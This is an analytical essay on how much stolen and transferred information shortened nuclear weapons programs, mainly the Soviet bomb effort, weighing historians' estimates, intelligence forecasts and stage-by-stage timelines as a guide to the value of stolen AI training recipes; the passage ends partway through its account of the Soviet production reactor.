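# How much did stolen and transferred information speed up nuclear weapons programs, and what does that suggest about stolen AI recipes?

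## What a bomb program has to do, and how time saved is measured

*Importing the Bomb* (Kroenig, 2009) counts nine countries that acquired nuclear weapons between 1945 and 2000. Several drew on transferred information, meaning designs, data, reports or instruction that one program gets from another by theft, sale or gift. Soviet spies brought home papers from the American project, and France gave Israel a weapon design along with a reactor. Historians, intelligence analysts and political scientists disagree about how much sooner such programs finished than they would have alone.

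The developer of a leading AI model has a written method for training it, called the AI recipe, which consists of the architecture, data preparation, settings, code and training schedule. A rival who stole the recipe without the finished model would still have to follow it to train a model. Nuclear history offers some evidence on how long that kind of work takes, but interpreting it requires a rough idea of what a bomb program does.

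### The work and where the money went

A bomb program begins with a government willing to pay for it. Ord (2022), in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, lists major political commitment among the things any country needed, and the American case supports this. For about three years from October 1939, a badly run committee oversaw the American effort, which spent about $15 million. General Leslie Groves took charge of the Manhattan Project in September 1942, and it spent more than a hundred times as much over the next three years.

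The program then needs fissile material, which is enriched uranium or plutonium. A country can enrich natural uranium, raising the share of the rare form that a bomb can use. Or it can put natural uranium into a reactor, where some of it turns into plutonium, and separate the plutonium chemically. Either route is enough, but the United States took both at once. The program also needs a working design. Finally, it has to make the parts, assemble them and, usually, test the weapon.

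Most of the Manhattan Project's money went into making fissile material. Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project* lists $1,890 million of spending to the end of 1945. About 84 percent went to Oak Ridge in Tennessee, home of the enrichment plants ($1,188 million), and Hanford in Washington State, where reactors made plutonium ($390 million). Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that designed the weapons, cost $74 million, or 4 percent. Labour followed much the same pattern. Ord puts peak employment at a little over 125,000 people in June 1944, with about two thirds of all person-years going into construction. The technical staff at Los Alamos numbered around 3,000, according to MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines* (1996).

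A task's share of the budget is a poor guide to its share of the time, though. Ord estimates that the American uranium bomb cost about three times as much as the plutonium bomb, yet the United States dropped them on Japan three days apart. Ord attributes this partly to good scheduling and to a budget that let managers spend more on whichever route was falling behind. Design also turned out to be much harder than its 4 percent share of the budget suggests. In May 1942 Robert Oppenheimer, the future director of Los Alamos, thought that three experienced theorists and perhaps as many younger ones could solve the theoretical problems. The first plan for the laboratory had room for 38 scientists and assistants. Stealing a finished design therefore saves a program little money but a lot of work by scarce scientists, and whether it saves any time depends on what else the program is waiting for.

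### What one program can get from another

The smallest piece of information one program can pass to another is that a route works. Before 1945, governments could not tell whether a bomb was years or decades away, and Ord likens their position to an auction in which every bidder pays, including the losers. Hiroshima showed every government, with or without spies, that a bomb could be built. Knowing what works also helps with smaller technical choices. British and German scientists each tested graphite, a material for controlling the reaction in a reactor, and wrongly concluded that it would not work. The Americans told the British about the mistake, but the Germans never discovered theirs and so depended on heavy water, a scarce alternative whose main source the Allies repeatedly sabotaged.

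Documents hold much more, including measurements, reports, drawings and, at best, a design already shown to work. Kroenig argues that engineers with a proven design can skip whole stages and concentrate on replication. Trained people, whether specialists sent by the supplier or a country's own scientists returning from a foreign laboratory, can supply what the documents leave out. Carrigan (2007), in *Learning to build the bomb*, reports that the returning scientists matter far more, since successful programs almost never recruited foreigners for significant work, but nearly all sent some of their own people abroad in the early years.

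Finally, a program can receive materials or plants, from a shipment of uranium to a complete facility that the supplier builds and even operates. The recipient may save time this way without learning much. Igor Kurchatov, who led the Soviet program, estimated that uranium captured in Germany let his first plutonium reactor start about a year earlier. Any estimate of the time saved by Soviet spying has to exclude that year.

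The usual explanation for why documents need people to complete them is tacit knowledge, the skill and judgement that people gain from practice and that documents do not fully convey. *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (MacKenzie and Spinardi, 1995) contrasts it with explicit knowledge, which can be recorded in words, symbols and diagrams and which anyone can therefore copy. Its everyday example of tacit knowledge is riding a bicycle. Most riders could not write down how they do it, and children learn by practising with an adult beside them.

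The same thing has happened in laboratories. In the 1930s, physicists at Berkeley published many papers on the cyclotron, an early particle accelerator, but other groups often failed to build one until somebody from Berkeley joined them. Dennis describes this in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, a 2013 article in the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence*. Carrigan gives a nuclear example from Iran, where engineers had ample written information on centrifuges, the spinning machines that enrich uranium. Many of the centrifuges still flew apart because the technicians had not learned an unwritten workshop habit. The Iranians lost a number of machines and, in Carrigan's estimate, probably weeks of work before they found the cause.

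The argument is about how long a lack of tacit knowledge delays a program, whether by weeks or by years. Dennis holds that this lack will seldom stop a program, but that it brings more early failures, higher costs and a later finish. He calls it a "show slower" but doesn't estimate the delay. One of his examples, the Livermore laboratory, is weak evidence for this. The United States founded Livermore in 1952 as a second weapons laboratory, and its first two tests failed even though it had access to everything Los Alamos had written down. But Livermore was deliberately trying something new, as Dennis acknowledges, so we can infer little from its failures about how a faithful copy would have gone. The need for skill can also fall over time. Dennis points to a standard method of copying DNA that once required a technician with "golden hands" in each laboratory, and that laboratories now buy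 a machine to do.

A recipient can also bring tacit knowledge of its own. MacKenzie concedes that some of what a weapons program needs can come from civilian nuclear power or ordinary military engineering, and suggests that people with a similar technical background can "repair" incomplete instructions. The ability to understand, check and use outside information is called absorptive capacity, a term from business research. *Absorptive Capacity* (1990), a paper about innovation in firms, defined it as the ability to "recognize the value of new information, assimilate it, and apply it" commercially, and argued that it depends largely on what the recipient already knows.

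A program needs people who read the information it receives, as well as people with the skill to use it. In 1941 the British sent Washington a copy of their MAUD report, which was ahead of American work on the theory of a bomb. Lyman Briggs, who ran the American committee, filed it away and did not show it to his scientists. Mark Oliphant, a physicist in the British program, discovered this only when he visited. He told the Berkeley physicist Ernest Lawrence about the British results, and the two of them pressed the case in Washington. Openly published results could also go unnoticed. Soviet physicists had reported the true qualities of graphite in an American journal in 1940, so the correction that the German program needed was already in print, but Ord finds no sign that the Germans noticed it.

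### Time saved, residual delay and the critical path

Two quantities matter for any transfer. The time saved is the date on which the program would have succeeded without the transfer (the counterfactual date) minus the date on which it did succeed. The residual delay is the time the recipient still needs after the transfer to reproduce the result. If stolen papers arrive in January 1950 and the recipient tests a weapon in January 1954, the residual delay is four years. If the recipient would otherwise have tested in January 1956, the papers saved two years.

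The problem is that nobody can observe the 1956 date. Residual delay runs between two events that actually happened, but it doesn't mean much without the counterfactual either. If a program needed four more years of work after receiving the papers, they helped little if it was four years from success anyway, and a great deal if it was ten years away. Residual delay also depends on when the clock starts. Spies rarely deliver everything at once, so an analyst who counts from the first useful document will report a longer delay than one who counts from the last.

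The starting date also affects estimates of time saved, because a common way to estimate a counterfactual date is to add the length of another program to the start of this one. Ord gives the length of the American program as six and a half years from the discovery of fission or three years from major commitment. Suppose a later program tests its first weapon five years after its government commits to it. It finished eighteen months early by the longer figure and two years late by the shorter one. The shorter figure is more comparable because both intervals begin with a government's commitment, but it leaves out any effect the transfer had on the commitment itself. Much of the effect of the MAUD report and Oliphant's visit came from persuading Washington to start in earnest, and measuring from September 1942 excludes that effect.

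Even when the dates are agreed, saving time at one stage may not make the program finish sooner. The critical path, the longest chain of dependent steps, sets the finishing date. In an invented program, obtaining fissile material takes 36 months and design takes 24, with both starting at the same time. Final assembly takes another 12 months and cannot begin until both are done, so the whole program takes 36 + 12 = 48 months.

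| Case | Material | Design | Assembly | Total months | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No transfer | 36 | 24 | 12 | 48 | none |
| Stolen design | 36 | 6 | 12 | 48 | 0 |
| Stolen design and plant data | 24 | 6 | 12 | 36 | 12 |
| Plant data only | 24 | 24 | 12 | 36 | 12 |
| Excellent plant data only | 12 | 24 | 12 | 36 | 12 |
| Stolen design and excellent plant data | 12 | 6 | 12 | 24 | 24 |

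A stolen design that cuts design work from 24 months to 6 saves 18 months of work, but the bomb is not ready any sooner because the program still has to wait 36 months for the material. If stolen plant data also cut that wait to 24 months, the program finishes a year earlier, as it would have without the stolen design. The design saves time only if the material takes less than 24 months. If excellent plant data cut that stage to 12 months, for example, a program with the stolen design finishes a year earlier than one that has to do the full 24 months of design work. The value of one stolen item therefore depends on what else the program has, and adding up the savings from each stage can greatly overstate or understate the total time saved.

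Such a table is seldom available for real programs. Ord's chart of what the bomb required shows which steps were necessary and how hard each one was, but as he points out, it leaves out their order, so it can't be used to find a critical path. A program may also gain something other than time. MacKenzie writes that stolen data gave the Soviet team the confidence to pursue fewer approaches in parallel. That saves people and money even if the program finishes no sooner.

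The invented program also always finishes, which real ones do not. Between 1981 and 1991 Iraq tried one enrichment method after another without success before it settled on a further one, by Kroenig's account, and it never built a weapon. Los Alamos itself came close to losing its plutonium route. The weapon it had first planned for plutonium turned out to be unworkable, the laboratory abandoned the plan in July 1944, and Oppenheimer considered resigning. A team with a proven design in its hands would have avoided that particular dead end. (Early warning can do harm as well: Ord suspects that the Americans might have dropped plutonium altogether had they seen the problem coming, and it worked out very well in the end.)

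Theft can therefore lower the risk of failure without saving any time on average. Of five programs like the one in the table, one might never find a working design while the other four finish in 48 months. With the stolen design, all five would finish, still in 48 months because they would have to wait for material. The average time among finishers would not change, but the failure rate would fall from one in five to zero. If the rescued program were also weak in other respects and needed 60 months, the average would rise to 50.4 months, and an analyst who compared only successful programs would conclude that the stolen design had slowed them down.

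## Estimates of how many years spying saved the Soviet Union

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb, a copy of the American plutonium design, on 29 August 1949, four years after Hiroshima. Soviet intelligence had received the design from both Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist in the British team at Los Alamos, and Ted Hall, the youngest physicist on the project. Estimates of how much time the spying saved range from none to about three years, and a simple but questionable calculation gives four. The estimates don't all measure the same thing, and almost no one who gives a number explains how to reach it.

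### The congressional figure of 18 months

*Soviet Atomic Espionage*, an April 1951 report by the staff of the US Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, concluded that four people had together advanced the Soviet atomic energy program by "18 months as a minimum". They were Fuchs, the British physicist Allan Nunn May, the Los Alamos machinist David Greenglass, and Bruno Pontecorvo, an Italian-born physicist who had worked on reactors in Canada.

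The 18-month figure is for the program as a whole, and the staff explained it in terms of the Soviet ability to mount an atomic attack if war came, which depends on how many bombs a country has as well as on when it tests the first one. Including Pontecorvo makes sense only on this reading. The committee had no proof that he had spied before he fled east in September 1950, but it assumed that the Soviet Union had everything he knew from then on. His knowledge could have helped it build more bombs in 1951, but could not have brought forward the August 1949 test unless he had been spying earlier. The staff's list of spies behind the 18 months also omits Hall, whose role became public only in 1995, and it may be wrong to include Pontecorvo.

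The staff gave reasons for thinking the gain was large, but no calculation. The United States had built three plants for enriching uranium, each using a different process, because it couldn't tell in advance which would work best. After the war it relied almost entirely on one process, the one Fuchs had worked on. The Soviet Union could therefore skip some expensive false leads. The staff also wrote that if the United States had known early in the Second World War what Soviet spies had learned by the end of 1945, its own project would "today be at least 18 months ahead" of where it stood.

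This thought experiment repeats the 18-month figure without supporting it. A saving of 18 months in one program is also no reason to expect the same saving in the other, because the two countries had different problems. A warning against the two inferior processes would have saved the Americans a great deal of money, but they had enough to build all three plants at once, so it is unclear how much sooner they would have finished. The Soviet program was short of uranium, which no American report could supply.

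The committee also had little reason to prefer a low figure. It said every known leak from an American site happened before the 1946 law that created the committee, so a high figure would reflect badly on the wartime Army rather than on the committee. But the staff printed only unclassified material, and they may have had better evidence for the number than they could publish.

### Holloway's date of 1951 or 1952

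The estimate that later writers rely on most comes from David Holloway, a Stanford historian who interviewed several of the leading Soviet bomb scientists. In *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994), he wrote that "the best estimates suggest" the Soviet Union could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without intelligence about the American one. The essay *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* quotes this passage and takes it to mean that spying saved two to three years. It calls the estimate a subjective guess by a very well-informed person, which seems right.

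The conversion makes Holloway's estimate look more precise than it is. His two calendar years run from January 1951, 16 months after the Soviet test, to December 1952, 40 months after it, so the saving could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3.3 years. The low end of that range is below the committee's minimum.

Holloway has been less specific elsewhere. Carnegie Quarterly's *Stalin & the Bomb* (1995), an article about his research, reports his belief that stolen secrets cut "months or even years" from the Soviet program. In the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *David Holloway's Interview* (2018), he said only that Soviet scientists would have gone ahead "more slowly" without the intelligence. The Federation of American Scientists wrote in August 1994 that Western spies might have saved their Soviet colleagues about two years "according to some estimates". Neither Holloway's book nor the Federation named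 the estimates it cited. These may well have been the same ones, so their agreement adds little evidence.

His reasons for believing in Soviet ability are easier to check. The country had strong schools of physics and radiochemistry before the war. By 1941 two of its physicists, Yakov Zeldovich and Yulii Khariton, had calculated how much uranium a bomb would need, starting from a published paper by Rudolf Peierls, whose work in Britain led to the MAUD report. Soviet scientists later developed the hydrogen bomb largely by themselves. Holloway argues that they could make good use of what the spies sent because they were so advanced. This is another example of absorptive capacity, and it limits the estimate of years saved, since a weaker team would have needed the papers more but got less out of them.

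The history of Soviet uranium enrichment gives a rough check on Holloway's dates. According to Holloway, the Soviet Union produced no highly enriched uranium until 1951, and if it had done so earlier, its first bomb would have been of the simpler uranium type. So even if Soviet scientists had failed to find a working plutonium design by themselves, they could have built a uranium bomb in 1951 or soon afterwards. That fits the earlier part of Holloway's range and suggests that the stolen plutonium design alone is unlikely to have saved much more than two or three years. Spying as a whole could have saved more, because the enrichment effort also had stolen papers to draw on.

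The answer also depends on which intelligence we imagine the Soviet Union doing without. Holloway's wording refers to information about the American bomb, but Soviet spies also obtained the British MAUD report in the autumn of 1941. Lavrentiy Beria, the head of the secret police, suspected a trap, and the report led to no action. In September 1942, after further intelligence about German work, Stalin signed an order for a small research project. Without any spying, that project might have started later, or not at all before Hiroshima, and the time saved by spying would then include part of the wartime head start.

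### Gordin's doubt and the reply to it

According to *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance*, Michael Gordin, a historian of science at Princeton, argued in *Red Cloud at Dawn* (2009) that the Soviets put so much work into checking, rechecking and adapting the stolen data that it is an open question whether they saved any time. He did grant that they "surely saved much uncertainty".

In a talk at the Carnegie Council, Gordin (2010) said the spies' papers were a haphazard selection, in English and often badly out of date. Beria, who by then ran the project, feared disinformation, so he set up parallel laboratories to verify the same material two or three times. Only the heads of large laboratories and their deputies could read it, after promising in writing not to share it. In *Contingencies of the early nuclear arms race*, a symposium on Gordin's book, Schweber, Wellerstein and colleagues (2011)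 add that captured and recruited German scientists formed the core of a separate effort to corroborate the spies' reports.

Gordin's case also rests on how much the Americans published. In August 1945 the US government released the Smyth Report, its official history of the Manhattan Project, and Soviet managers had it translated and widely distributed. Gordin said the censors had tried to keep out anything that a well-equipped laboratory could not work out within one to two years. Even if they succeeded, a reader could still have saved months on many questions without a spy's help. Barton Bernstein, another historian in the symposium, thinks it is unclear how much the report sped up the Soviet bomb, because so much of the Soviet work remains secret.

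In the same talk, Gordin said that without spies the Soviets would probably have managed "in not much longer". His view is perhaps best read as saying that spying saved a little time, with a serious possibility that it saved none.

*Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* makes the natural reply that checking a design is usually easier than deriving one. A team that works out its own design also has to test it, so some of the checking would have happened anyway. A team with stolen papers avoids searching for the right approach. How much this helps depends on how long the search would have taken and how often the team repeats its checks. Suppose a problem has four possible approaches, only one of which works, and each takes six months to try. A team that tries them one after another in random order will need 15 months on average. If a spy has told the team which one works, it can check that approach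 twice and still finish in 12 months. Checking it three times takes 18 months, which is longer than the average without the spy. A team with enough people to try all four at once needs only six months, so the tip saves it labour but no time.

Kurchatov's view of the papers supports the reply. He saw more of the intelligence than any other Soviet scientist, and Carnegie Quarterly quotes him writing to the official Mikhail Pervukhin that it let the program "bypass many very labor-intensive phases of working out the problem". But he may have had an interest in praising the material, since he depended on the intelligence service for more of it, and he was writing about labour rather than time.

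Most of Kurchatov's colleagues never knew that the papers existed. He would suggest a promising line of research at a meeting, and the physicists would then do the work themselves. In the Atomic Heritage Foundation interview, Holloway said that they "had to redo everything" because nobody could cite the real source. This supports Gordin on the amount of repetition, but the papers could still save time, because Kurchatov's guidance could spare the physicists other measurements that would have led nowhere.

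Dated laboratory records could settle much of this if they showed when a stolen result reached a Soviet laboratory, how long the staff took to confirm it, and how long a comparable group took to find it independently. The hydrogen bomb offers something close to such a comparison, and it does not support the argument that checking a stolen result is faster than discovering it. In 1948 Fuchs passed on an American concept, which went to a group under Zeldovich but not to a second group that included the physicist Andrei Sakharov. The first Soviet thermonuclear design to be tested, in 1953, was Sakharov's. This comparison may not apply to the atomic bomb, because the stolen hydrogen bomb concept dated from 1946, when the Americans had no working hydrogen bomb. The plutonium design that the Soviets copied had already exploded over Nagasaki, so time spent checking it was much less likely to be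 wasted.

Gordin's concession that the papers reduced uncertainty suggests that they also saved time on average. Suppose that without the papers the Soviet Union had been equally likely to succeed in 1949, 1951 or 1953. Papers that guaranteed success in 1949 would have saved two years on average, though they might have saved none, since the program might have succeeded in 1949 without them. Reducing uncertainty would leave the average date unchanged only if the papers also removed an equal chance of finishing early. An early finish was not very likely, since the Soviet project missed its first target date, 1947, even with the papers.

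### What the participants thought

The people who ran the Soviet project expected copying to be quicker. According to Gordin's book, Stalin chose to follow the American path because he believed it was the "fastest" and the "most reliable". Khariton, who directed the Soviet weapons laboratory, told Holloway that he and Kurchatov copied the American bomb because they were under pressure to build one quickly. These expectations are good reason to think the stolen design was useful, but they don't measure how much time it saved. Khariton and Kurchatov also had reason to fear for their lives if the test failed, so they might well have preferred a proven design even if it saved no time. The only participant's estimate that Holloway reports is Kurchatov's, that uranium captured in Germany saved a year.

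Many Soviet physicists learned the extent of the spying only when it became public in Russia in the late 1980s. They were shocked, having taken the Western stories for propaganda. A low estimate of its importance protected their achievement, while intelligence veterans had the opposite interest. The Federation of American Scientists quotes Anatoli Yatskov, who had run spies from New York, as claiming that the FBI had uncovered "perhaps less than half" of his network. If true, this would mean that there were more spies than the known ones, but it can't tell us how many months or years the spying saved.

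Hall had a different reason for wanting his spying to have mattered. After his exposure in 1995, he suggested that the United States might otherwise have dropped a bomb on China "in 1949 or the early fifties". This defends his spying only if the American monopoly would have lasted noticeably longer without him. Hall gave no number of years and called such talk "purely hypothetical".

### Why the American forecasts do not show a saving of four years

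Five days before the Soviet test, the CIA circulated a report that still gave mid-1953 as the most probable date for a first Soviet bomb. The test came nearly four years earlier than that, but the difference doesn't necessarily show how much time spying saved.

The CIA's forecast left out spying, but it would show when the Soviets would have built a bomb without spies only if it was right about everything else, and the CIA was wrong about a good deal else. Steury's *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (2005), an article by a member of the CIA's history staff, shows that the analysts made no allowance for espionage. As late as July 1950, they did not believe that the Soviets had gained anything from penetrating the Manhattan Project.

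Its analysts relied on prewar geological surveys to judge how much uranium the Soviets had, and they kept to that judgement when reports from a chemical plant in East Germany pointed to a much larger program. They also misjudged how far the work had progressed. In June 1947 they assumed that the Soviets had at best a small experimental reactor, as the Americans had in December 1942. They concluded that the Soviets could have a bomb in January 1950 at the earliest if they now moved at the American pace. January 1950 is 31 months after June 1947, the same time the Americans took to get from their first reactor to their first test in July 1945.

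In fact the Soviet experimental reactor had started in December 1946. Adding the same 31 months gives July 1949, one month before the real test. So if the CIA had known when the reactor started, the American timetable would have given it an almost exact forecast with no allowance for spying. The spying may still have saved time, because without it a poorer country recovering from invasion might have been much slower than the Americans. The analysts' error came from growing pessimism about Soviet prospects. Over the following year they moved their most probable date to 1953, probably because they believed that export controls and the shortage of uranium were slowing the program.

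Other forecasters had the same problem and predicted very different dates. Gordin's *How Long Until Armageddon?* collects a number of their predictions, and the table below adds a few from his talk and from Steury. The last column shows how much time spying would have saved if each forecast had correctly predicted when the Soviet Union would get the bomb without it.

| Forecaster | Date of forecast | Expected first bomb | Implied saving in years |
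|---|---|---|---|
| Irving Langmuir, chemist | autumn 1945 | spring 1948 | about −1 |
| Leo Szilard, physicist | October 1945 | late 1951 | about 2 |
| General Groves | November 1945 | probably 1965 | about 16 |
| Hans Bethe and Frederick Seitz, physicists | 1946 | about 1951 | about 2 |
| British Joint Intelligence Committee | July 1948 | January 1951 | 1.4 |
| CIA | July 1948 | mid-1953 | nearly 4 |

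The CIA's forecast is no better a basis for estimating the time saved than Groves's or Langmuir's. Nobody would use Groves's to argue that Fuchs and his colleagues saved the Soviet Union 16 years, or Langmuir's to argue that they delayed it by one. Kurchatov's first target of 1947 makes comparing forecasts with the real date look even odder. He set that target with the stolen papers at hand, so the comparison would imply that a program with spies finished two years later than it should have.

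The forecasters disagreed because they made different assumptions. Groves's estimate was long partly because he had secretly secured 97 percent of the world's known uranium for the United States and Britain, which he couldn't tell Congress. Physicists who had met their Soviet counterparts before the war thought more highly of them. None of the forecasters knew when the Soviet project had begun. Bernstein calls even the careful forecasts "really near-guesses". Gordin adds that most forecasters were vague about whether "having the bomb" meant understanding how to make one, testing one or owning a stockpile, and that people who said "five years" in 1945 were still saying it in 1949.

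Gordin also argues that the shorter forecasts were closer partly by luck. The difficulties with uranium and heavy industry that Groves predicted did delay the Soviets, but he did not foresee how hard Stalin would push a ruined economy to overcome them. The two-year savings that follow from Szilard's and Bethe's forecasts match Holloway's estimate, but they are not evidence for it, because neither man was estimating how much time spying saved.

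### The estimates as shares of the whole program

Converting each estimate into a share of the time the program would have taken without the spies makes the Soviet case easier to compare with others. The Soviet program took four years, from August 1945, when Stalin made the bomb a crash program, to August 1949. If the spying saved 1.5 years, the program would have taken 5.5 years without it, a saving of 27 percent (1.5 / 5.5).

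The table below shows the same calculation for the other estimates. It also repeats the calculation with a start date of early 1943, when Kurchatov took charge of the wartime project, which makes the actual time 6.5 years. All the percentages are calculated from the historians' estimates, and none of the historians gives them.

| Estimate | Years saved | Saved, from August 1945 | Remaining, from August 1945 | Saved, from early 1943 | Remaining, from early 1943 |
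|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gordin's doubt | 0 | 0% | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| Joint Committee's minimum | 1.5 | 27% | 73% | 19% | 81% |
| Holloway, lower figure | 2 | 33% | 67% | 24% | 76% |
| Holloway, upper figure | 3 | 43% | 57% | 32% | 68% |

The committee's figure of at least 18 months described the whole program in 1951, so applying it to the first test, as the table does, is an assumption. The resulting 27 percent is also a minimum. Holloway's row uses the usual estimate of two to three years. His full range of dates for a first test without spying runs from the start of 1951 to the end of 1952, which would mean that spying saved 25 to 45 percent of the time the test would otherwise have taken, counted from August 1945.

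In every row, more than half of the time remains, and moving the start back to 1943 makes the same saving look even smaller. Neither starting date is clearly right. Counting from 1943 treats two and a half years of laboratory work as equal to the same length of full effort. Holloway estimates that the project employed about a thousand people or fewer in early 1945, and in May of that year its leaders asked for only 400 more. By 1951, more than 600,000 people were working on the Soviet bomb in some way, most of them in mining and construction. But counting from August 1945 leaves out the years when Kurchatov was already reading stolen reports and deciding what his laboratory should work on.

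## What the stolen papers did at each stage of the Soviet programs

Kurchatov was reading stolen reports by March 1943, six and a half years before the Soviet Union tested its first bomb. The reports covered nearly every part of the work, but they could bring the test forward only where they shortened a step that its date depended on. Historians now know the dates of the main steps well enough to check where this happened. Most of the dates below come from *The Soviet Atomic Bomb* (2001) by Shamberg, an economist who spent most of his career in the Soviet academic system and drew on Russian documents and memoirs. People who helped run the project wrote several of those memoirs, so the dates in them are probably more reliable than the views on who deserves credit.

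| Date | Event | Months after the crash program began |
|---|---|---|
| September 1941 | First report of the British work reaches Moscow | |
| February 1943 | Government sets up Kurchatov's laboratory | |
| 20 August 1945 | Stalin orders a crash program | 0 |
| October 1945 | Beria receives a detailed plan of the American plutonium bomb | 2 |
| 25 December 1946 | Experimental reactor starts | 16 |
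| June 1948 | Production reactor starts | 34 |
| January 1949 | Designers solve the last main problems of the bomb | 41 |
| Early August 1949 | Plutonium parts for the bomb are ready | 47 |
| 29 August 1949 | First test | 48 |

### What Kurchatov could do with the wartime papers

Stalin distrusted the early reports as much as Beria did. Even after the government set up a laboratory, it gave Kurchatov very few resources. In April 1944 he had 74 employees, 25 of them scientists. So for most of the war, a few people in Moscow were reading about one of the largest industrial projects in the world but had no means of copying it.

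The most useful information from these years was also the shortest. Each discovery fits into a sentence, and Kurchatov's colleagues needed no further help to follow it up. Soviet physicists had concluded in 1940 that a reactor would need enriched uranium, because they had considered only one way of arranging the fuel. According to Ord, they learned from spies in March 1943 that the Americans and British were working on reactors that ran on natural uranium. They looked at the problem again and found a workable arrangement almost at once. That same month they learned that such a reactor would produce plutonium and that plutonium could be used in a bomb. An American journal had published some of the relevant physics in 1940, but the Soviets read the article only after the spies had alerted them to the subject.

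By July 1943 Kurchatov had gone through 237 American reports. Ord describes them as abstracts and summaries, so they may have contained less information than 237 full reports would. About two thirds dealt with producing fissile material: 61 with reactors, 55 with the chemistry of uranium and 47 with enrichment. Only 10 were about a uranium bomb. A 1944 batch ran to about 3,000 pages, and one postwar Soviet estimate put the total at 10,000 pages.

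Nobody has a full list of what was stolen, even now. The Moscow Times' *Historians Unmask Fourth Soviet Spy in U.S. Manhattan Nuclear Project* reports that Harvey Klehr and John Earl Haynes identified Oscar Seborer, an engineer at Los Alamos, as a spy about 70 years after he worked there. They were still waiting for the US government to release files that would show what he handed over.

The historian Richard Rhodes, whose work Ord relies on, thinks spying saved the Soviet Union two years, mainly because Kurchatov learned of the plutonium route in March 1943 instead of August 1945. Kurchatov did use some of those 29 months. He started designing a reactor in 1943, and by August 1945 a Moscow factory had changed its process and replaced its equipment to make graphite pure enough for one. Without the spies, this work would presumably have begun after Hiroshima.

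The Americans isolated plutonium in early 1941 and ran their first reactor in December 1942, just under two years later. If the Soviet effort had begun in August 1945 and moved at the same pace, its first reactor would have started in the middle of 1947, about six months later than it did. This estimate is rough. The Soviets might have been quicker, because they would have had published American results to work from, or slower, because they were working in a ruined country. Either way, Kurchatov had so few people and so little uranium before 1945 that 29 months' notice probably saved him much less than 29 months.

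### The decision of August 1945 and the Smyth Report

Stalin's spies told him about the American test of July 1945, but he ordered a crash program only after Hiroshima. On 20 August he signed a decree that made Beria head of a Special Committee with power over every ministry the project might need. The news of Hiroshima was public, so espionage probably did not affect when Stalin made this decision, but it did affect what the committee could do next. The decree gave Beria control of all atomic intelligence, and in September the committee created a bureau to translate and process the stolen papers.

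The Smyth Report, published eight days before the decree, gave Soviet engineers much of the same information without espionage. It covered reactors, plutonium production and uranium enrichment methods, but its editors left out the design of the plutonium bomb. Ord thinks it helped the Soviets relatively little, since they already knew most of its contents and used it mainly to confirm what the spies had sent. Gordin considers it more useful. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* quotes him calling it a "checklist of problems" and a "primer in nuclear engineering" for the thousands of people who joined the project.

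Both accounts may be right, because they concern different readers. Kurchatov found little in the Smyth Report that was new to him, but he could give it to factory engineers who were not allowed to see the stolen papers.

The Smyth Report also alerted Soviet readers to a problem the Americans had meant to keep secret: reactor poisoning, in which by-products of the reaction build up and slow or stop it. The first version included a sentence about the problem, which the editors cut from the second. Within a few months, Soviet readers had compared the two versions sentence by sentence, found the omission and realised that the problem must be important.

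Because the stolen papers and the Smyth Report overlapped, it is hard to say how much each contributed. Shamberg writes that the Soviets chose their main method of enriching uranium thanks to the Smyth Report, but Kurchatov had already concluded from the stolen reports in 1943 that this was the main American method. Either source alone would probably have led him to the same choice. From August 1945 onwards, the stolen papers can be fully credited only with what the Smyth Report left out, chiefly the bomb design and a good deal of engineering detail.

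### Uranium and the first reactor

Kurchatov's most serious shortage in 1945 was uranium. He needed about 50 tons of pure metal for an experimental reactor. When the government first ordered uranium mining in November 1942, it had aimed for 4 tons of uranium salts a year. In April 1945 the Soviet mines employed only 565 people, and donkeys and sometimes camels carried ore down from the Pamir mountains. Spies did little to relieve the shortage. One of them, probably the British diplomat Donald Maclean, helped explain it in February 1945 by reporting that the Americans and British were cornering the world market.

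In May 1945 a Soviet mission that included Khariton and the physicist Isaak Kikoin went to Germany to see what was left of the German project. They found about 100 tons of uranium compounds, some of which the Germans had taken from Belgium. The uranium reached the Soviet Union at the end of the year. A factory near Moscow turned it into metal between June and November 1946, and Kurchatov started the reactor on 25 December. Suitable graphite had been in production since 1945, and Kurchatov had been working on the design for more than three years. The reactor started within weeks of the last delivery of metal, so a shortage of uranium had almost certainly delayed it.

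The spies had sent a lot of material about this stage, including the reports on uranium chemistry and 29 reports on graphite reactors. The Americans had already shown that an experimental reactor would work, but Kurchatov still built one because he needed it to determine the size and operating limits of a production reactor. German specialists also helped. About 300 were working in the Soviet Union by the end of 1948, and one, Nikolaus Riehl, received the country's highest civilian decoration for his work on producing pure uranium metal.

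Soviet metallurgists took 23 months to solve the problem of making uranium metal, a stage that was clearly holding up the Soviet program. They made their first ingot in December 1944 and solved the problem in November 1946, though for much of that time they had hardly any uranium to practise on. The United States also took 23 months. Soviet veterans have boasted that their country needed only six, but they count from June 1946.

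Kurchatov estimated that the German uranium saved about a year. Ord takes this estimate from Rhodes and doesn't explain how Kurchatov arrived at it, but Shamberg's figures for the tons of uranium supplied by other sources make it believable.

| Year | Soviet Central Asia | Eastern Europe |
|---|---|---|
| 1946 | no figure | 60 |
| 1947 | 66 | 209 |
| 1948 | 136 | 447 |
| 1949 | 200 | 979 |
| 1950 | 258 | 1,623 |

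Without the German uranium, Kurchatov would have had to get 50 tons from mines that were only just starting to produce. Eastern Europe supplied 60 tons in all of 1946, as ore that the factory would still have had to refine. The factory took about 11 months from receiving the German uranium to finishing the metal. If it had started with the 1946 ore, the experimental reactor would probably have started in the second half of 1947, six months to a year later than it did.

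The German uranium was valuable because the Soviet program had almost no other uranium when it arrived. By the end of 1947, the other mines in the table had supplied more than three times as much, so the same 100 tons would have made little difference if they had arrived two years later.

### The production reactor and the wait for plutonium

Design work on a production reactor had begun under Kurchatov by March 1946, nine months before the experimental reactor first ran. About 45,000 people, most of them prisoners, built the complex in the Urals that housed the production reactor. It started in June 1948, broke down several times and had to close for major repairs from January to the end of March 1949. Kurchatov had access to stolen reports on graphite reactors and to the Smyth Report's general account of them, and he had noticed the clue about reactor poisoning. This information didn't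 prevent the breakdowns, which came from faults specific to the Soviet reactor.

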